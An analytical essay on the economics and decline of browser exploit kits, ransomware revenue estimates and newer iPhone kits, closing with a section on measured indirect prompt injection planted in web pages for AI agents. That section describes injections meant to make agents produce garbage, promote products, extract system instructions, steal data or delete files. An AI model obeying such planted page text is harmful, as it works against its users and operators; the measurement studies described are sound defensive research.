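In early July 2015, an intruder published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. The files included exploits for Flash bugs that Adobe didn't know about. Trend Micro found the first of these exploits in Angler on 7 July, a day before Adobe fixed the bug, and another on 11 July, three days before Adobe fixed that one.

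Paunch's associates had advertised budgets of $100,000 and more for new exploits, but Angler's developers got these two for free. Anyone could copy them, and by the end of the year at least four kits had both.

Angler's traffic and the number of sites sending it visitors both peaked when the kit gained the two exploits, while the number of server addresses hardly changed. A new exploit doesn't bring in visitors by itself, so Angler's customers presumably bought more traffic while each visit was more likely to end in an infection.

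Cisco also recorded a jump in CryptoWall infections that July and attributed it to the first Hacking Team bug. Most of those infections probably came after Adobe released its fix, since Angler had the exploit for only about a day before then. The leak was valuable to Angler because it provided a working exploit at the start of the patch gap, when almost nobody had updated.

### How quickly Flash bugs reached the kits

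Trend Micro listed 17 bugs that exploit kits added in 2015, with the dates when each was patched and when Trend Micro first saw a kit use it. Fifteen were in Flash, although the accompanying text says 13. The text also says three were zero-days, but by the list's dates, kits were using five before they were patched. One of those five is doubtful, because Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash* dates its patch two days earlier than Trend Micro does.

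For each of the other ten Flash bugs, an exploit first appeared in a kit four to 29 days after the patch. The median for all 15 bugs was seven days after the patch. Angler was the first kit with an exploit for 11 of the 15. According to Trend Micro, kit authors found some of these bugs by studying the patches, as attackers had done with Java.

This was much faster than a few years earlier. In Symantec's data for 2009 to 2012, attackers took about two years to switch to a different bug. Faster updating may be part of the reason. Cisco found that many users moved quickly to the Flash version Adobe released on 2 February 2015, whereas most Java users had taken months to update. If people update within weeks, an exploit that arrives six months after the patch will work on few of them.

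Recorded Future ranked the bugs most strongly linked to 108 exploit kits between January and September 2015. Flash accounted for eight of the top ten, with the two Hacking Team bugs third and fifth. The ranking counts mentions on websites and criminal forums rather than attacks, and the top bug had only 410 mentions. The 2014 Internet Explorer bug that made up a fifth of Angler's exploits in July isn't in the top ten. News coverage adds mentions whether or not attackers use a bug much, and the Hacking Team leak was widely covered.

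But the evidence for Flash's dominance doesn't depend on that ranking. Talos's 75 percent is a share of the exploits one kit served, and Cisco later reported that Flash made up 80 percent of successful exploit attempts in Nuclear. Microsoft's 2015 shares were higher, at 93 to 99 percent, probably because it counted objects embedded in web pages, which would leave out exploits for the browser itself.

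### Why ransomware suited exploit kits

More than 60 percent of the Angler infections in the Talos study delivered ransomware, mainly CryptoWall 3.0 and TeslaCrypt 2.0. Both encrypted the victim's files and demanded payment for the key. Most of the other infections delivered Bedep, a program that installed further malware, often to fake clicks on adverts. The mix was very different in 2012, when about half of the visits to attack domains led to droppers.

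Before ransomware, an attacker usually needed someone else to make money from an infected PC, such as a buyer for stolen passwords or a client who paid for installs. A home computer with nothing worth stealing earned the attacker little more than the price of an install. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) points out that ransomware removes these middlemen. The attacker profits from the files' value to their owner, so family photos that no criminal would buy could bring in several hundred dollars.

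Earlier ransomware only locked the screen. *Ransomware*, a 2012 study for Symantec by O'Gorman and McDonald, describes malware that displayed a message supposedly from the local police, accusing the user of viewing illegal pornography and demanding a fine of up to $200. It usually arrived by drive-by download, often through adverts on pornographic sites, which made the accusation more believable. Victims bought a prepaid voucher from a shop and typed in its code. The criminals then typically sold the codes at a discount, so they still needed a middleman. They rarely unlocked the computer, and many versions of the malware had no unlock function.

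Removing the malware got rid of a screen locker, but it did not restore files that CryptoWall had encrypted. Attackers who encrypted files also had a reason to restore them after payment, because victims would not pay if they heard that paying didn't work. According to Cisco, many ransomware operations had elaborate customer support. Victims could also pay them directly in bitcoin.

Ransomware was a poor fit for the pay-per-install trade, in which a broker could install several clients' malware on the same machine. A ransom note prompts the owner to clean the machine, which removes the other clients' malware too. O'Gorman and McDonald therefore expected malware distributors to refuse ransomware, which would force its operators to arrange their own distribution. Renting an exploit kit was an obvious way to do that.

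### The $60 million estimate

Talos estimated how much one Angler operator earned from ransomware. The 13-hour log came from one of this operator's servers, and a health server monitored 147 of them over a month.

| Step | Talos's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors served an exploit, per server | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Share infected | 40% | 3,600 infections |
| Share given ransomware | 62% | 2,232 ransomware infections |
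| Share who paid | 2.9% | About 65 payments |
| Average ransom | $300 | $19,419 per server |
| Servers in a month | 147 | $2.85 million a month |
| Months in a year | 12 | $34 million a year |

Biasini told SC Magazine that Talos rounded the $34 million down to $30 million, then doubled it to $60 million for Angler as a whole because the operator was responsible for about half of the activity Talos had seen. In its 2016 report, Cisco instead says that the $30 million covers only the servers at Limestone, and that the same operator earned as much again from servers at Hetzner. Cisco still attributes half of all Angler activity to this operator, which would put the whole kit's income at about $120 million a year. It doesn't mention this, and it may not have intended the change.

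These figures are gross income. The operator used stolen cards to pay for servers, but presumably had to buy traffic and pay Angler's authors, and perhaps the ransomware's authors.

### Addresses, exploits and infections

Talos's summary describes the operator as targeting up to 90,000 victims a day. That is the number of addresses in one server's log, and the operator used about five servers a day. If the other servers were as busy, roughly 440,000 addresses a day reached Angler pages. Only about 9,000 of the 90,000 addresses received an exploit. The computers at the other addresses presumably had no bug that Angler could use, or its filters turned them away.

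The whole estimate is scaled up from this one log, which may not be typical. The server sent pages to about 60,000 addresses in its busiest hour, so most of its visitors came in one burst. A server without such a burst would have had far fewer visitors.

The number of servers isn't certain either. The Talos report says that the health server communicated with 280 addresses over 30 days, and later that it monitored 147 servers, without explaining the difference. The lower number fits Cisco's own traffic data, because 147 servers over 30 days is about five a day, or about half of the eight to 12 Angler addresses that Cisco saw active each day.

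The 40 percent infection rate comes from Cisco's earlier research, covering December 2014 to May 2015. Cisco described it as the share of users encountering an Angler landing page who were compromised, compared with 20 percent for other widely used kits in 2014. Biasini applied it to visitors who were served an exploit, a much smaller group. On the server with the log, 40 percent of all visitors would be 36,000 infections, four times the number of visitors who received an exploit. The rate therefore can't apply to everyone who reached that server, and only Biasini's use of it works. Cisco doesn't explain how it identified compromised users.

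If 3,600 of the 90,000 addresses ended up infected, Angler's success rate per visitor was 4 percent, compared with 9 to 14 percent on Blackhole's panels. Angler's log may include crawlers and other unwanted visitors that Blackhole's panels left out, so the lower rate doesn't show that Angler was the worse kit. But the 40 percent figure isn't evidence that Angler was three or four times as effective as Blackhole.

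The 62 percent is an average for Angler infections in general. Talos also found that the servers at Limestone and Hetzner delivered only ransomware. If that was true of all this operator's servers, the monthly income rises from $2.85 million to $4.6 million. But Cisco's 2016 report gives about 60 percent as the share for this operation, and the two statements can't both be right.

The assumed ransom of $300 is probably too low, since Cisco reported a range of $300 to $500. But multiplying July's figure by 12 probably inflates the estimate, because Angler had two new zero-days that month.

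A comparison with another count of ransomware attacks suggests that the estimate is too high overall. Talos's inputs imply about 328,000 ransomware infections a month from this one operator, or nearly 11,000 a day. *Protecting Your Networks from Ransomware*, a guide for organisations, reports about 1,000 ransomware attacks a day in 2015 from all sources. The guide's count may well cover only a small part of the world's attacks, but it would have to miss more than 90 percent of them to be consistent with Talos's inputs.

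### Where the 2.9 percent came from

The share of victims who paid is the input with the weakest support. Biasini took it from a US government alert, CISA's *Crypto Ransomware*, which took it from a study of screen lockers by O'Gorman and McDonald. In the autumn of 2012, they examined the server behind one screen locker that demanded $200. On a single day, 5,700 internet addresses connected to the server and 168 people, or 2.9 percent, entered what looked like a valid voucher code.

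The CISA alert describes the 5,700 as computers compromised in one day, but O'Gorman and McDonald counted connections, and a locked computer could connect on several days. The alert also treats the 168 apparent codes as payments. It puts the criminals' profit at $33,600 a day or $394,400 a month, although 30 days at that daily rate would bring in about $1 million.

The monthly figure is lower because the researchers counted 68,000 different addresses over the month and assumed a payment from 2.9 percent of them. If every day had been like the one they examined, about 5,000 people would have entered a code, or 7.4 percent of the 68,000. So even for this screen locker, the share of victims who paid could have been well above 2.9 percent, or below it if many of the codes were fake.

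The figure could be higher or lower for ransomware that encrypts files. Victims had more to lose, but the ransom was larger, some people had backups, and buying bitcoin was harder than buying a voucher at a shop.

Infopackets' *CryptoWall Ransomware Infects 600k PCs* reports research by the security company Dell SecureWorks on an earlier period of CryptoWall's activity. Over six months, victims paid for 1,683 of nearly 625,000 infected computers. That's 0.27 percent, less than a tenth of Talos's figure. This rate is a better match for Angler's payload because it covers the same family of ransomware and a much longer period than one day. It could still be too low for Angler if Angler's victims were richer, since more than 66,500 of the infected computers were in Vietnam, where a typical ransom of $500 was a lot of money.

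The table below shows the operator's yearly income at different infection rates and shares of victims who paid, with Talos's other inputs unchanged. Ten percent was the usual infection rate of a good kit in 2012, 20 percent is Cisco's figure for other kits, and the middle column is only an illustration.

| Infection rate | 0.27% pay | 1% pay | 2.9% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 million | $3.0 million | $8.6 million |
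| 20% | $1.6 million | $5.9 million | $17.1 million |
| 40% | $3.2 million | $11.8 million | $34.3 million |

The highest figure is 43 times the lowest, mostly because of differences in the share of victims who paid. The figures in the left-hand column are probably too low, because the CryptoWall victims who paid gave an average of about $655. With that average and a 40 percent infection rate, the operator would earn about $7 million a year. Doubling that, as Talos did, gives about $14 million for all of Angler.

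Even at this lower estimate, ransomware would have been far more profitable than selling installs. It would have earned about $1.09 for each computer Angler infected, including those that didn't receive ransomware, compared with $0.10 to $0.18 for an American install a few years earlier. Talos's own inputs give $5.39 per infection.

### Checking the estimate against bitcoin payments

Bitcoin keeps a public record of every payment, so researchers can add up ransoms if they know which addresses belong to the criminals. Their totals are much smaller than Talos's:

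- *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) identified 3,730 ransom payments to CryptoWall, worth $2.2 million in total. In Talos's model, 9,515 victims of one Angler operator paid every month.
- Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues, in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end*, traced at least $16 million from 19,750 likely victims of ten ransomware families over two years. Campus Technology's *Ransomware Extorts $25 Million in Payments over 2 Years* (2017) reports a higher figure from an earlier presentation of the research.
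- Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced at least $12.8 million for 35 families from 2013 to mid-2017.

None of these studies is a fair test of the July estimate. The first could use only addresses that were already public. Huang and colleagues had no CryptoWall addresses active between May and October 2015, and the ten families they studied don't include TeslaCrypt. Neither CryptoWall nor TeslaCrypt is among the 15 leading families in Paquet-Clouston and colleagues' study. The researchers therefore missed most of the ransoms that Angler's victims would have paid that summer. One of Huang's co-authors told NYU Tandon School of Engineering that the $16 million was "definitely an underestimate".

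Even so, Angler alone would have earned $60 million a year, almost five times the annual income that the $25 million figure implies for more than 30 kinds of ransomware together. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues warn that security companies have commercial reasons to misstate such figures and rarely disclose their methods. Talos did disclose its inputs, and its web page had sliders that let readers vary some of them. Its estimate depended heavily on one day's voucher codes from 2012, which readers who saw only the headline would not have known.

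### What the victims lost

Victims' losses were probably much larger than the criminals' income. Talos's inputs imply that the owners of about 319,000 computers a month, 97.1 percent of the operator's ransomware victims, did not pay. Many of them would still have lost files or spent time and money on repairs. If those losses averaged only $100, an illustrative figure, they came to about $32 million a month, 11 times the $2.85 million in ransoms. CISA's alert lists kinds of loss, such as disrupted work and the cost of restoring systems, but gives no total.

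An estimate of ransom income is a poor measure of harm, because when a smaller share of victims pay, the criminals earn less but more people are left without their files. Replacing a payment rate of 2.9 percent with 0.27 percent cuts the estimated ransom total by more than 90 percent, while slightly increasing the number of victims who didn't pay.

Some victims could recover their files without paying, either from backups or with free decryption tools. The tools were possible because many ransomware authors had made mistakes in their encryption. By 2018, an international project called No More Ransom offered more than 40 of these tools. A tool that appeared a year after the infection helped only victims who had kept their encrypted files.

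## Why exploit kits declined

Between 2013 and 2017, police arrested the people behind Blackhole and Angler, researchers got many kit servers shut down, and software makers restricted the plugins that kits attacked. Any of these could have caused the decline, so it helps to compare their dates with measurements of kit traffic.

The measurements that cover both arrests come from Microsoft. They give the share of computers running its security software that detected a particular kit during a quarter. Microsoft warns that these rates don't measure successful attacks.

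| Quarter | Kit | Share of computers that detected it | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2013 | Blackhole | 0.88% | |
| April–June 2013 | Blackhole | 0.35% | |
| July–September 2013 | Blackhole | 0.17% | |
| October–December 2013 | Blackhole | 0.17% | Arrest of Blackhole's author |
| July–September 2015 | Angler | 0.71% | Hacking Team leak |
| October–December 2015 | Angler | 0.92% | Action against Angler's servers |
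| January–March 2016 | Angler | 0.53% | Angler stops for several weeks |
| April–June 2016 | Angler | 0.40% | Arrest of the Lurk group |

### The arrest of Blackhole's author

By the time Russian police arrested Paunch in October 2013, Blackhole's rate had fallen by four fifths, and it didn't fall further that quarter. Microsoft attributes part of the earlier fall to a change in the kit. During the first half of 2013, Blackhole dropped its exploit for the Java bug of June 2012, even though other attackers were still using that bug more than any other. It isn't clear why the exploit was dropped.

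The arrest may have had an effect even though the rate stayed flat afterward, because pages that attackers had planted on hacked sites could have kept triggering detections by Microsoft's software after the kit behind them stopped working. Packet Storm's *Blackhole's back* describes how Blackhole got no new exploits after the arrest and its customers switched to Angler and other kits. Someone later revived Blackhole from leaked code, with the old Java and PDF exploits and an up-to-date payload.

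*SIRv16*, a Microsoft blog post, links some of the fall in Java exploits in 2013 to the arrest. But Java exploits fell in every quarter of that year, so the arrest can't have started the decline.

Other kits then competed to replace Blackhole, and Angler succeeded. At the end of 2015, Angler reached a slightly larger share of Microsoft's users than Blackhole had in early 2013. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft's detection methods and its users had changed, but the trade had clearly recovered from losing its leading kit.

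### Angler and the Lurk group

In early June 2016, Russian police arrested about 50 people over Lurk, a program used to steal about $45 million from Russian banks and companies. Angler disappeared within a week. Kaspersky (2016), which assisted in the arrests, concluded from Lurk's servers that the same group had developed Angler and rented it out. According to *Angler by Lurk*, the group wanted to expand its business. It had used Lurk only against Russian organisations, while Angler's customers attacked people all over the world.

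Biasini had also found a link between Lurk and Angler. He looked up the registrations of more than 125 domains that controlled Lurk and found that one account owned about 85 percent of them. The same account owned a domain that supplied payloads to an Angler server, and others that sent visitors to Angler. Biasini warns that this doesn't prove a single group ran everything, since several criminals could have used one account. Angler's disappearance within days of the arrests makes the link more convincing.

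It is less clear that the arrests caused the fall in traffic. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016) reported that total exploit-kit traffic in mid-June was 96 percent lower than at the beginning of April. Much of that fall came before the arrests. Nuclear closed at the end of April, apparently because Check Point had published a report on it. Angler's traffic was dropping sharply by mid-May, and SecurityWeek, citing the same researchers, dates the start of its decline to early April. On 11 May, Proofpoint saw Neutrino deliver CryptXXX, ransomware it had previously seen only from Angler. Someone distributing a major ransomware was therefore already trying another kit about three weeks before the arrests.

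Microsoft recorded a much smaller change. Its rates for Angler, RIG and Neutrino add up to 0.65 percent for the first quarter of 2016 and 0.60 percent for the second. The change may be small because a quarterly rate counts a computer that encountered Angler once in April the same as one that encountered it every week until June, so most of a collapse late in the quarter would not show up.

Many of Angler's customers kept their sources of visitors and switched to other kits. Biasini saw one network of redirects, which had sent people to Angler more than a year earlier, switch to RIG and Neutrino. But Proofpoint noted that two major groups seemed to have suspended their campaigns rather than change kits. The remaining kits reportedly raised their prices.

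Neutrino led the market for about three months before its operators reportedly restricted it to selected customers, which left RIG as the largest kit. Microsoft had regularly blocked Angler more than a million times a month in early 2016, according to *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 22* (Avena, Capriotti and colleagues, 2017). RIG never came close to that level, and by the spring of 2017 it was declining too. Unlike Blackhole, which was replaced within two years by a kit at least as large, Angler had no successor of its size.

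### Action against servers

In October 2015 Talos published its findings on Angler's servers at Limestone Networks. Kaspersky's *Angler Exploit Kit is 50% down, a large ransomware campaign dismantled* repeated a press report that Talos had effectively wiped out half of Angler's activity. The 50% figure probably comes from Talos's estimate that one operator accounted for half of the Angler activity it had seen, rather than from a measured drop.

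Microsoft recorded a 30 percent rise in Angler's rate that quarter, from 0.71 to 0.92 percent. The rate might have risen further without the action, but Angler's operators could easily rent more servers from another company.

Angler's rate dropped in the following quarter. This could have been a delayed effect of Talos's action, but RIG's rate fell by half in the same quarter and Neutrino's by almost two thirds, and Talos had taken no action against either. Angler also stopped for several weeks at the start of 2016 and then came back.

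In 2017, the security company RSA coordinated a takedown targeting RIG's servers. PRODAFT's *RIG Exploit Kit* (2023) says RIG cut back its operations significantly as a result. Unit 42's *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* (2017) shows that customers were already leaving. RIG lost about half its traffic after a long-running campaign called pseudo-Darkleech disappeared at the end of March. It lost half of the rest in May, after another campaign, EITest, switched to a different kind of fraud. RSA's action may have contributed to the second drop, but Unit 42 says the setbacks from such actions weren't permanent.

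### How Java stopped being worth attacking

Software makers restricted Java first and Flash several years later.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Internet Explorer 11 let security software check a page before loading plugins |
| December 2013 | Firefox began asking before it ran Java |
| January 2014 | Java began to require applets to carry a digital signature by default |
| September 2014 | Internet Explorer began blocking outdated versions of Java |
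| July 2015 | Windows 10 came with a new browser, Edge, that couldn't run Java |
| September 2015 | Chrome dropped the plugin system that Java needed |
| December 2016 | Chrome began asking before it ran Flash on many sites |
| March 2017 | Firefox dropped every plugin except Flash |
| August 2017 | Firefox began asking before it ran Flash |
| December 2020 | Adobe ended support for Flash |

Microsoft thinks the changes to Internet Explorer, Edge and Java probably caused the fall in Java exploits. In the first quarter of 2013, 0.72 percent of its users' computers detected an exploit for the Java bug of June 2012. From mid-2015 to mid-2016, that rate stayed below 0.02 percent, although the exploit was still the most common one for Java. Part of this fall comes from how Microsoft counted, because its software did not detect the Java exploit if Internet Explorer 11 blocked the page before Java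 loaded.

Angler's lack of Java exploits in July 2015 is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how Microsoft counted. Patching can't be the main reason for it, since many people still had an old copy of Java. In 2012 a kit could have attacked those copies without the user noticing, but by 2015 the user would often have seen a warning first, or the browser would have refused to load Java.

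Another possible explanation is that Angler's developers had just received two excellent Flash exploits for free, and most people with Java also had Flash, so a Java exploit would have added few victims. But this doesn't explain why they would remove a Java exploit they already had. Microsoft lists one from 2013 among Angler's known exploits, and keeping it would have taken almost no work. They may have thought that a Java warning would alert a user whom a Flash exploit could infect silently. RIG's developers seem to have been less worried about this, since Microsoft still listed three old Java exploits for RIG in 2016.

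The restrictions are therefore the most likely reason Angler abandoned Java, but they didn't reduce exploit-kit attacks overall. Angler's rate in Microsoft's figures peaked after it had dropped Java, when it relied mainly on Flash.

### Flash and the shrinking number of targets

Kit traffic collapsed in the spring of 2016, several months before Chrome began asking users before running Flash and more than a year before Firefox did, so default blocking can't have started the decline. Most victims weren't using those browsers anyway. Check Point found that 99 percent of the people Sundown infected were using Internet Explorer, and none were using Chrome.

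Flash had become harder to exploit before it was switched off. Adobe added several defences, including one from Windows 10 that makes it harder for attackers to take control of a program by corrupting its memory. Microsoft, which helped with this work, counted fewer Flash zero-days in the first half of 2016 than in comparable periods of 2015. Kit developers also added fewer exploits for Flash bugs that Adobe had already patched.

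The Magnitude kit was using one Flash exploit from April 2016 at least five days before Adobe released a patch, so by the dates it was a zero-day. But according to a Microsoft blog post copied by Vulners, it worked only on older versions of Flash, because Adobe's new defences already protected the latest one.

Attackers responded by targeting other software. Flash's share of the plugin objects that Microsoft found on malicious pages fell from 99.2 percent at the end of 2015 to 69.3 percent in the second quarter of 2016, while Silverlight's share rose. Kits also went back to exploiting bugs in Internet Explorer itself. Recorded Future linked one of these bugs to exploit kits more than any other bug in 2016. Microsoft had patched it in May of that year, and kits took about two months to add it.

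Meanwhile, people were leaving Internet Explorer. Unit 42 cites a May 2017 count in which Internet Explorer 11 and Edge together had only 19 percent of the desktop browser market. That count excludes older versions of Internet Explorer, which Sundown also infected. Avena and colleagues add that kits often didn't show their landing pages to computers running Windows 10, because an attack would probably fail and might expose the kit.

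For users who switched, automatic updates closed much of the gap between a patch's release and its installation. In early January 2017, Sundown added an exploit for an Edge bug that Microsoft had patched a couple of months earlier. By then, Edge had installed the patch by default on most machines.

### Why no kit replaced Angler

The arrests fit Angler's sudden end, but they don't explain why rivals made up for the loss of Blackhole but not Angler. Angler's developers may have been harder to replace. They had been first with most of the new exploits of 2015, so their arrest probably explains some of the shortage of new exploits after June 2016. But kits were already adding fewer Flash exploits in the first half of 2016, while Angler was still running.

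IT-Online's *Welcome to the era of exploits* (2017) reports that Kaspersky's researchers attributed the decline to the big kits leaving the market and software makers fixing bugs faster. Faster fixes made it much more expensive to keep a kit both effective and profitable. An exploit that works on fewer people and for a shorter time is a worse investment at the same price. As of June 2017, no major kit had used a zero-day for more than a year.

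Removing weak features seems to best explain why the decline lasted, but only if that includes the hardening of Flash and the move away from Internet Explorer. Restricting Java alone sent attackers to Flash. By the time Flash was also hard to exploit, no other plugin was as widely installed, and Internet Explorer, the browser kits could still attack, was losing users. It also helped that most people could do without the plugins, whereas an AI agent may not be able to stop reading the web.

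### Email, fake installers and support scams

Attackers had other ways to install malware, so fewer exploit-kit attacks did not necessarily mean fewer victims. According to MacSurfer's *Microsoft report*, attackers' use of deceptive tactics, mainly bundling malware with programs that people chose to download, more than tripled in the last quarter of 2013. The increase suggests that criminals had found a substitute for Blackhole.

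The figure probably comes from Microsoft's malware removal tool, which cleaned 17.8 of every 1,000 computers that quarter, up from 5.6 in the quarter before. Most of that rise was due to a change in December, when Microsoft updated the tool to remove Rotbrow, a supposed browser protector that had existed since at least 2011 and had recently begun installing other malware. The tool then removed infections that had built up over months or years. The tripling therefore doesn't show that Blackhole's customers had moved to deceptive downloads, though such downloads were certainly common.

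Email was the main alternative in 2016. SC Magazine's *69% of email attacks with malicious attachments in Q2 contained Locky* refers to ransomware that its customers spread both by email and through Neutrino. When Neutrino's activity fell later that year, Microsoft saw Locky move increasingly to email. Some attachments were Office documents with malicious macros, small programs that run inside the document. A macro doesn't need an unpatched bug if the attacker can persuade the recipient to run it.

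Email attacks briefly fell along with exploit kits in June 2016, when Necurs, a network of infected computers that sent hundreds of millions of malicious emails a day, also went offline. Necurs returned after about three weeks and resumed sending the Locky ransomware, but Angler did not return. Criminals who wanted to spread ransomware that summer could therefore go back to email more easily than to a kit of Angler's quality.

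The most direct evidence of displacement comes from hacked sites that Unit 42 watched in 2017, where attackers kept their supply of visitors and changed only what they did with them. Some sites sent visitors to RIG one day and to a fake Flash installer the next, with the same malware in both cases. Others showed a message that the browser was missing a font and offered a malicious file to fix it. EITest's operators gave up malware altogether and sent visitors to technical support scam pages, which claimed the computer was infected and kept reopening when the user tried to close them.

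Some of the harm therefore shifted to other kinds of attack, but it probably also fell for people who were reasonably careful. Someone who met a fake installer in 2017 could decline it, an option the newspaper reader in 2013 didn't have with a drive-by download. How many people declined is unknown, and a support scam may cost its victim more than a banking Trojan would have, so these figures don't show whether total losses fell.

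### RIG in the 2020s

RIG kept working against people who still used Internet Explorer. PRODAFT, a security company that gained access to RIG's control panel, counted 81,220 attempted attacks in the two months before the kit shut down in 2021, of which 17,647 (22 percent) succeeded. RIG later returned with two newer Internet Explorer exploits, and its success rate reached 30 percent in 2022.

The 30 percent that PRODAFT calls an all-time high is lower than an earlier figure from the security company Trustwave. eWeek's *RIG 3.0 Exploit Kit Infects Millions, Most Notably Adobe Flash Users* reports that Trustwave researchers watched RIG's two main servers for about six weeks in 2015. They recorded about 3.5 million visits to its landing pages and 1.25 million successful attacks, a success rate they put at about 34 percent.

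RIG's success rate was similar in both periods, but its recorded traffic fell by about 98 percent, from about 83,000 visits a day in Trustwave's figures to about 1,300 attempts a day in PRODAFT's. The real fall may be smaller. By the later period, RIG checked each visitor's browser before passing it to the exploit server, so PRODAFT may have counted only people who looked vulnerable. That check would also help explain why RIG still succeeded so often with old exploits.

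PRODAFT listed seven older exploits on the server, including one for Flash and none for Java. Customers were actively using only two of the seven. All seven appeared to be modified versions of code that others had published. PRODAFT still considered RIG a significant threat in 2023, but Malwarebytes said in *Internet Explorer users still targeted by RIG exploit kit* (2023) that it saw a few attacks a week and that RIG was no longer a real threat. One of the criminals who had sent visitors to RIG had also tried fake browser updates in 2022.

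### Exploit kits for iPhones

The newest kits attack phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits that could take over iPhones running any version of iOS from 13.0 to 17.2.1. As with Blackhole, a landing page picks the exploit for each visitor. Taking over an iPhone requires several exploits, so the kit runs them in a chain, each getting past a different defence. Coruna stops if the user is browsing privately or has turned on Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting.

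Google first found parts of Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected people. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone and stole cryptocurrency wallets. Underhill (2026) reports that the kit compromised thousands of iPhones. Google doesn't know how it passed from one group to the next, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

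Those criminals relied on the patch gap, as Blackhole's customers had. Apple had fixed the browser bug behind Coruna's newest chain in January 2024, almost two years before the fake finance sites appeared, and the kit doesn't work on current versions of iOS.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports a second set of iPhone exploits, which several surveillance companies and suspected government hackers have used since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. DarkSword uses six bugs, some of them zero-days at the time, and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Apple had patched all six by the release of iOS 26.3.

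Some of DarkSword's users were as careless as the customers of the old exploit kits. One group added an exploit for iOS 18.7, but a mistake in its code sent the exploit to every iPhone, regardless of iOS version.

Coruna and DarkSword don't need a plugin because both start with bugs in WebKit, the part of the iPhone's browser that displays web pages. Apple can't remove WebKit the way browser makers removed the Java plugin, so it can only fix the bugs and make them harder to exploit. That seems to have kept such attacks expensive, since governments and their suppliers had Coruna before ordinary criminals did.

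## What has been measured of web attacks on AI agents

Attacks on web-reading agents rely on text planted in web pages rather than bugs like those in WebKit. Researchers have searched copies of the web for such text, tested it on AI models, and looked for signs that anyone makes money from it.

### Eight pages in a million

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest search. It covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of what the public web archive Common Crawl collected in October 2025.

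The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions, and searched for all of them at once. They chose this method because machine-learning detection would have needed too much computing power for that many pages. They got 27,860 matches on 999 hosts. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection.

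Two reviewers removed these by hand. They grouped matches with the same wording and position on the page, inspected a sample of 1,000 groups, gave very similar cases the same label, and checked the rest individually. A match counted only if it was an instruction to an AI system, not a quotation or explanation of one. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000.

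The line between quoting and instructing isn't always clear. For example, Unit 42's article on injections quotes commands aimed at AI agents, but it also opens with a note instructing agents not to follow them.

The true number must be higher. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents while giving Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. The phrase list misses most injections in other languages, in images or in disguised text. It also misses instructions that sound normal, so the search may be worst at finding the most convincing attacks. For example, a page posing as software documentation can tell a coding agent to buy a licence without using any of the 3,963 phrases.

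In 2008, Google reported that 1.3 percent of searches returned at least one page linked to drive-by downloads. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how often agents encounter pages containing injections. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most common on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth.

### Mostly site owners

Site operators planted 80.6 percent of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6 percent were in material that a site hosts for other people, such as job postings, and 1.8 percent were in comments and similar posts from users. Blackhole's customers, by contrast, mostly planted their code on other people's sites.

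More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. The researchers counted every match in a header as an injection without reviewing it, which seems safe because such phrases have no normal use in a header.

To learn more about what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found these injections by searching for the phrases directly, so the extra cases can't be used to estimate prevalence. The combined set has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

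| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting copyright or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the model's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

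The researchers class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but one injection can have several labels, and the two groups are largely the same websites. Since there are 2,042 hosts in total, at least 1,617 must appear in both rows. The owner typically seems to want to stop AI companies from copying the site and tries to ruin the copy, for example by asking for a list of random numbers. The list of purposes has no entry for payments, so the researchers probably found few or no injections aimed at them.

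Just 54 templates (sets of sentences that differ only in details such as a number or a topic) made up 95 percent of the injections. Often one owner had put the same line on every page, so the repetition doesn't necessarily mean that people share a toolkit. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single host. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, nearly always on one page each, and almost the same number of hosts used a header called X-LLM. I suspect one operator or one piece of software accounts for about half of the hosts in the study.

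The injections also stay up for a long time. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8 percent already had an injection then. By comparison, half of the exploit kits' attack domains were active for less than 2.5 hours. An owner who adds a line to their own site has no reason to move it, and nobody is trying to take it down. Injections in the visible part of a page's code, such as those in job listings, disappeared faster, and about a third were gone by January 2026.

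### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search of Common Crawl. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the matches were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Some site owners tried to help by telling AI systems what to include in a summary.

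A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files. Google thought these were mostly individual site owners' experiments and pranks, and didn't expect the deletion commands to work. It found few of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized" that research at scale. The 13 extraction attempts in the table are consistent with this, but both searches used Common Crawl and lists of known phrases, so they would miss many of the same injections.

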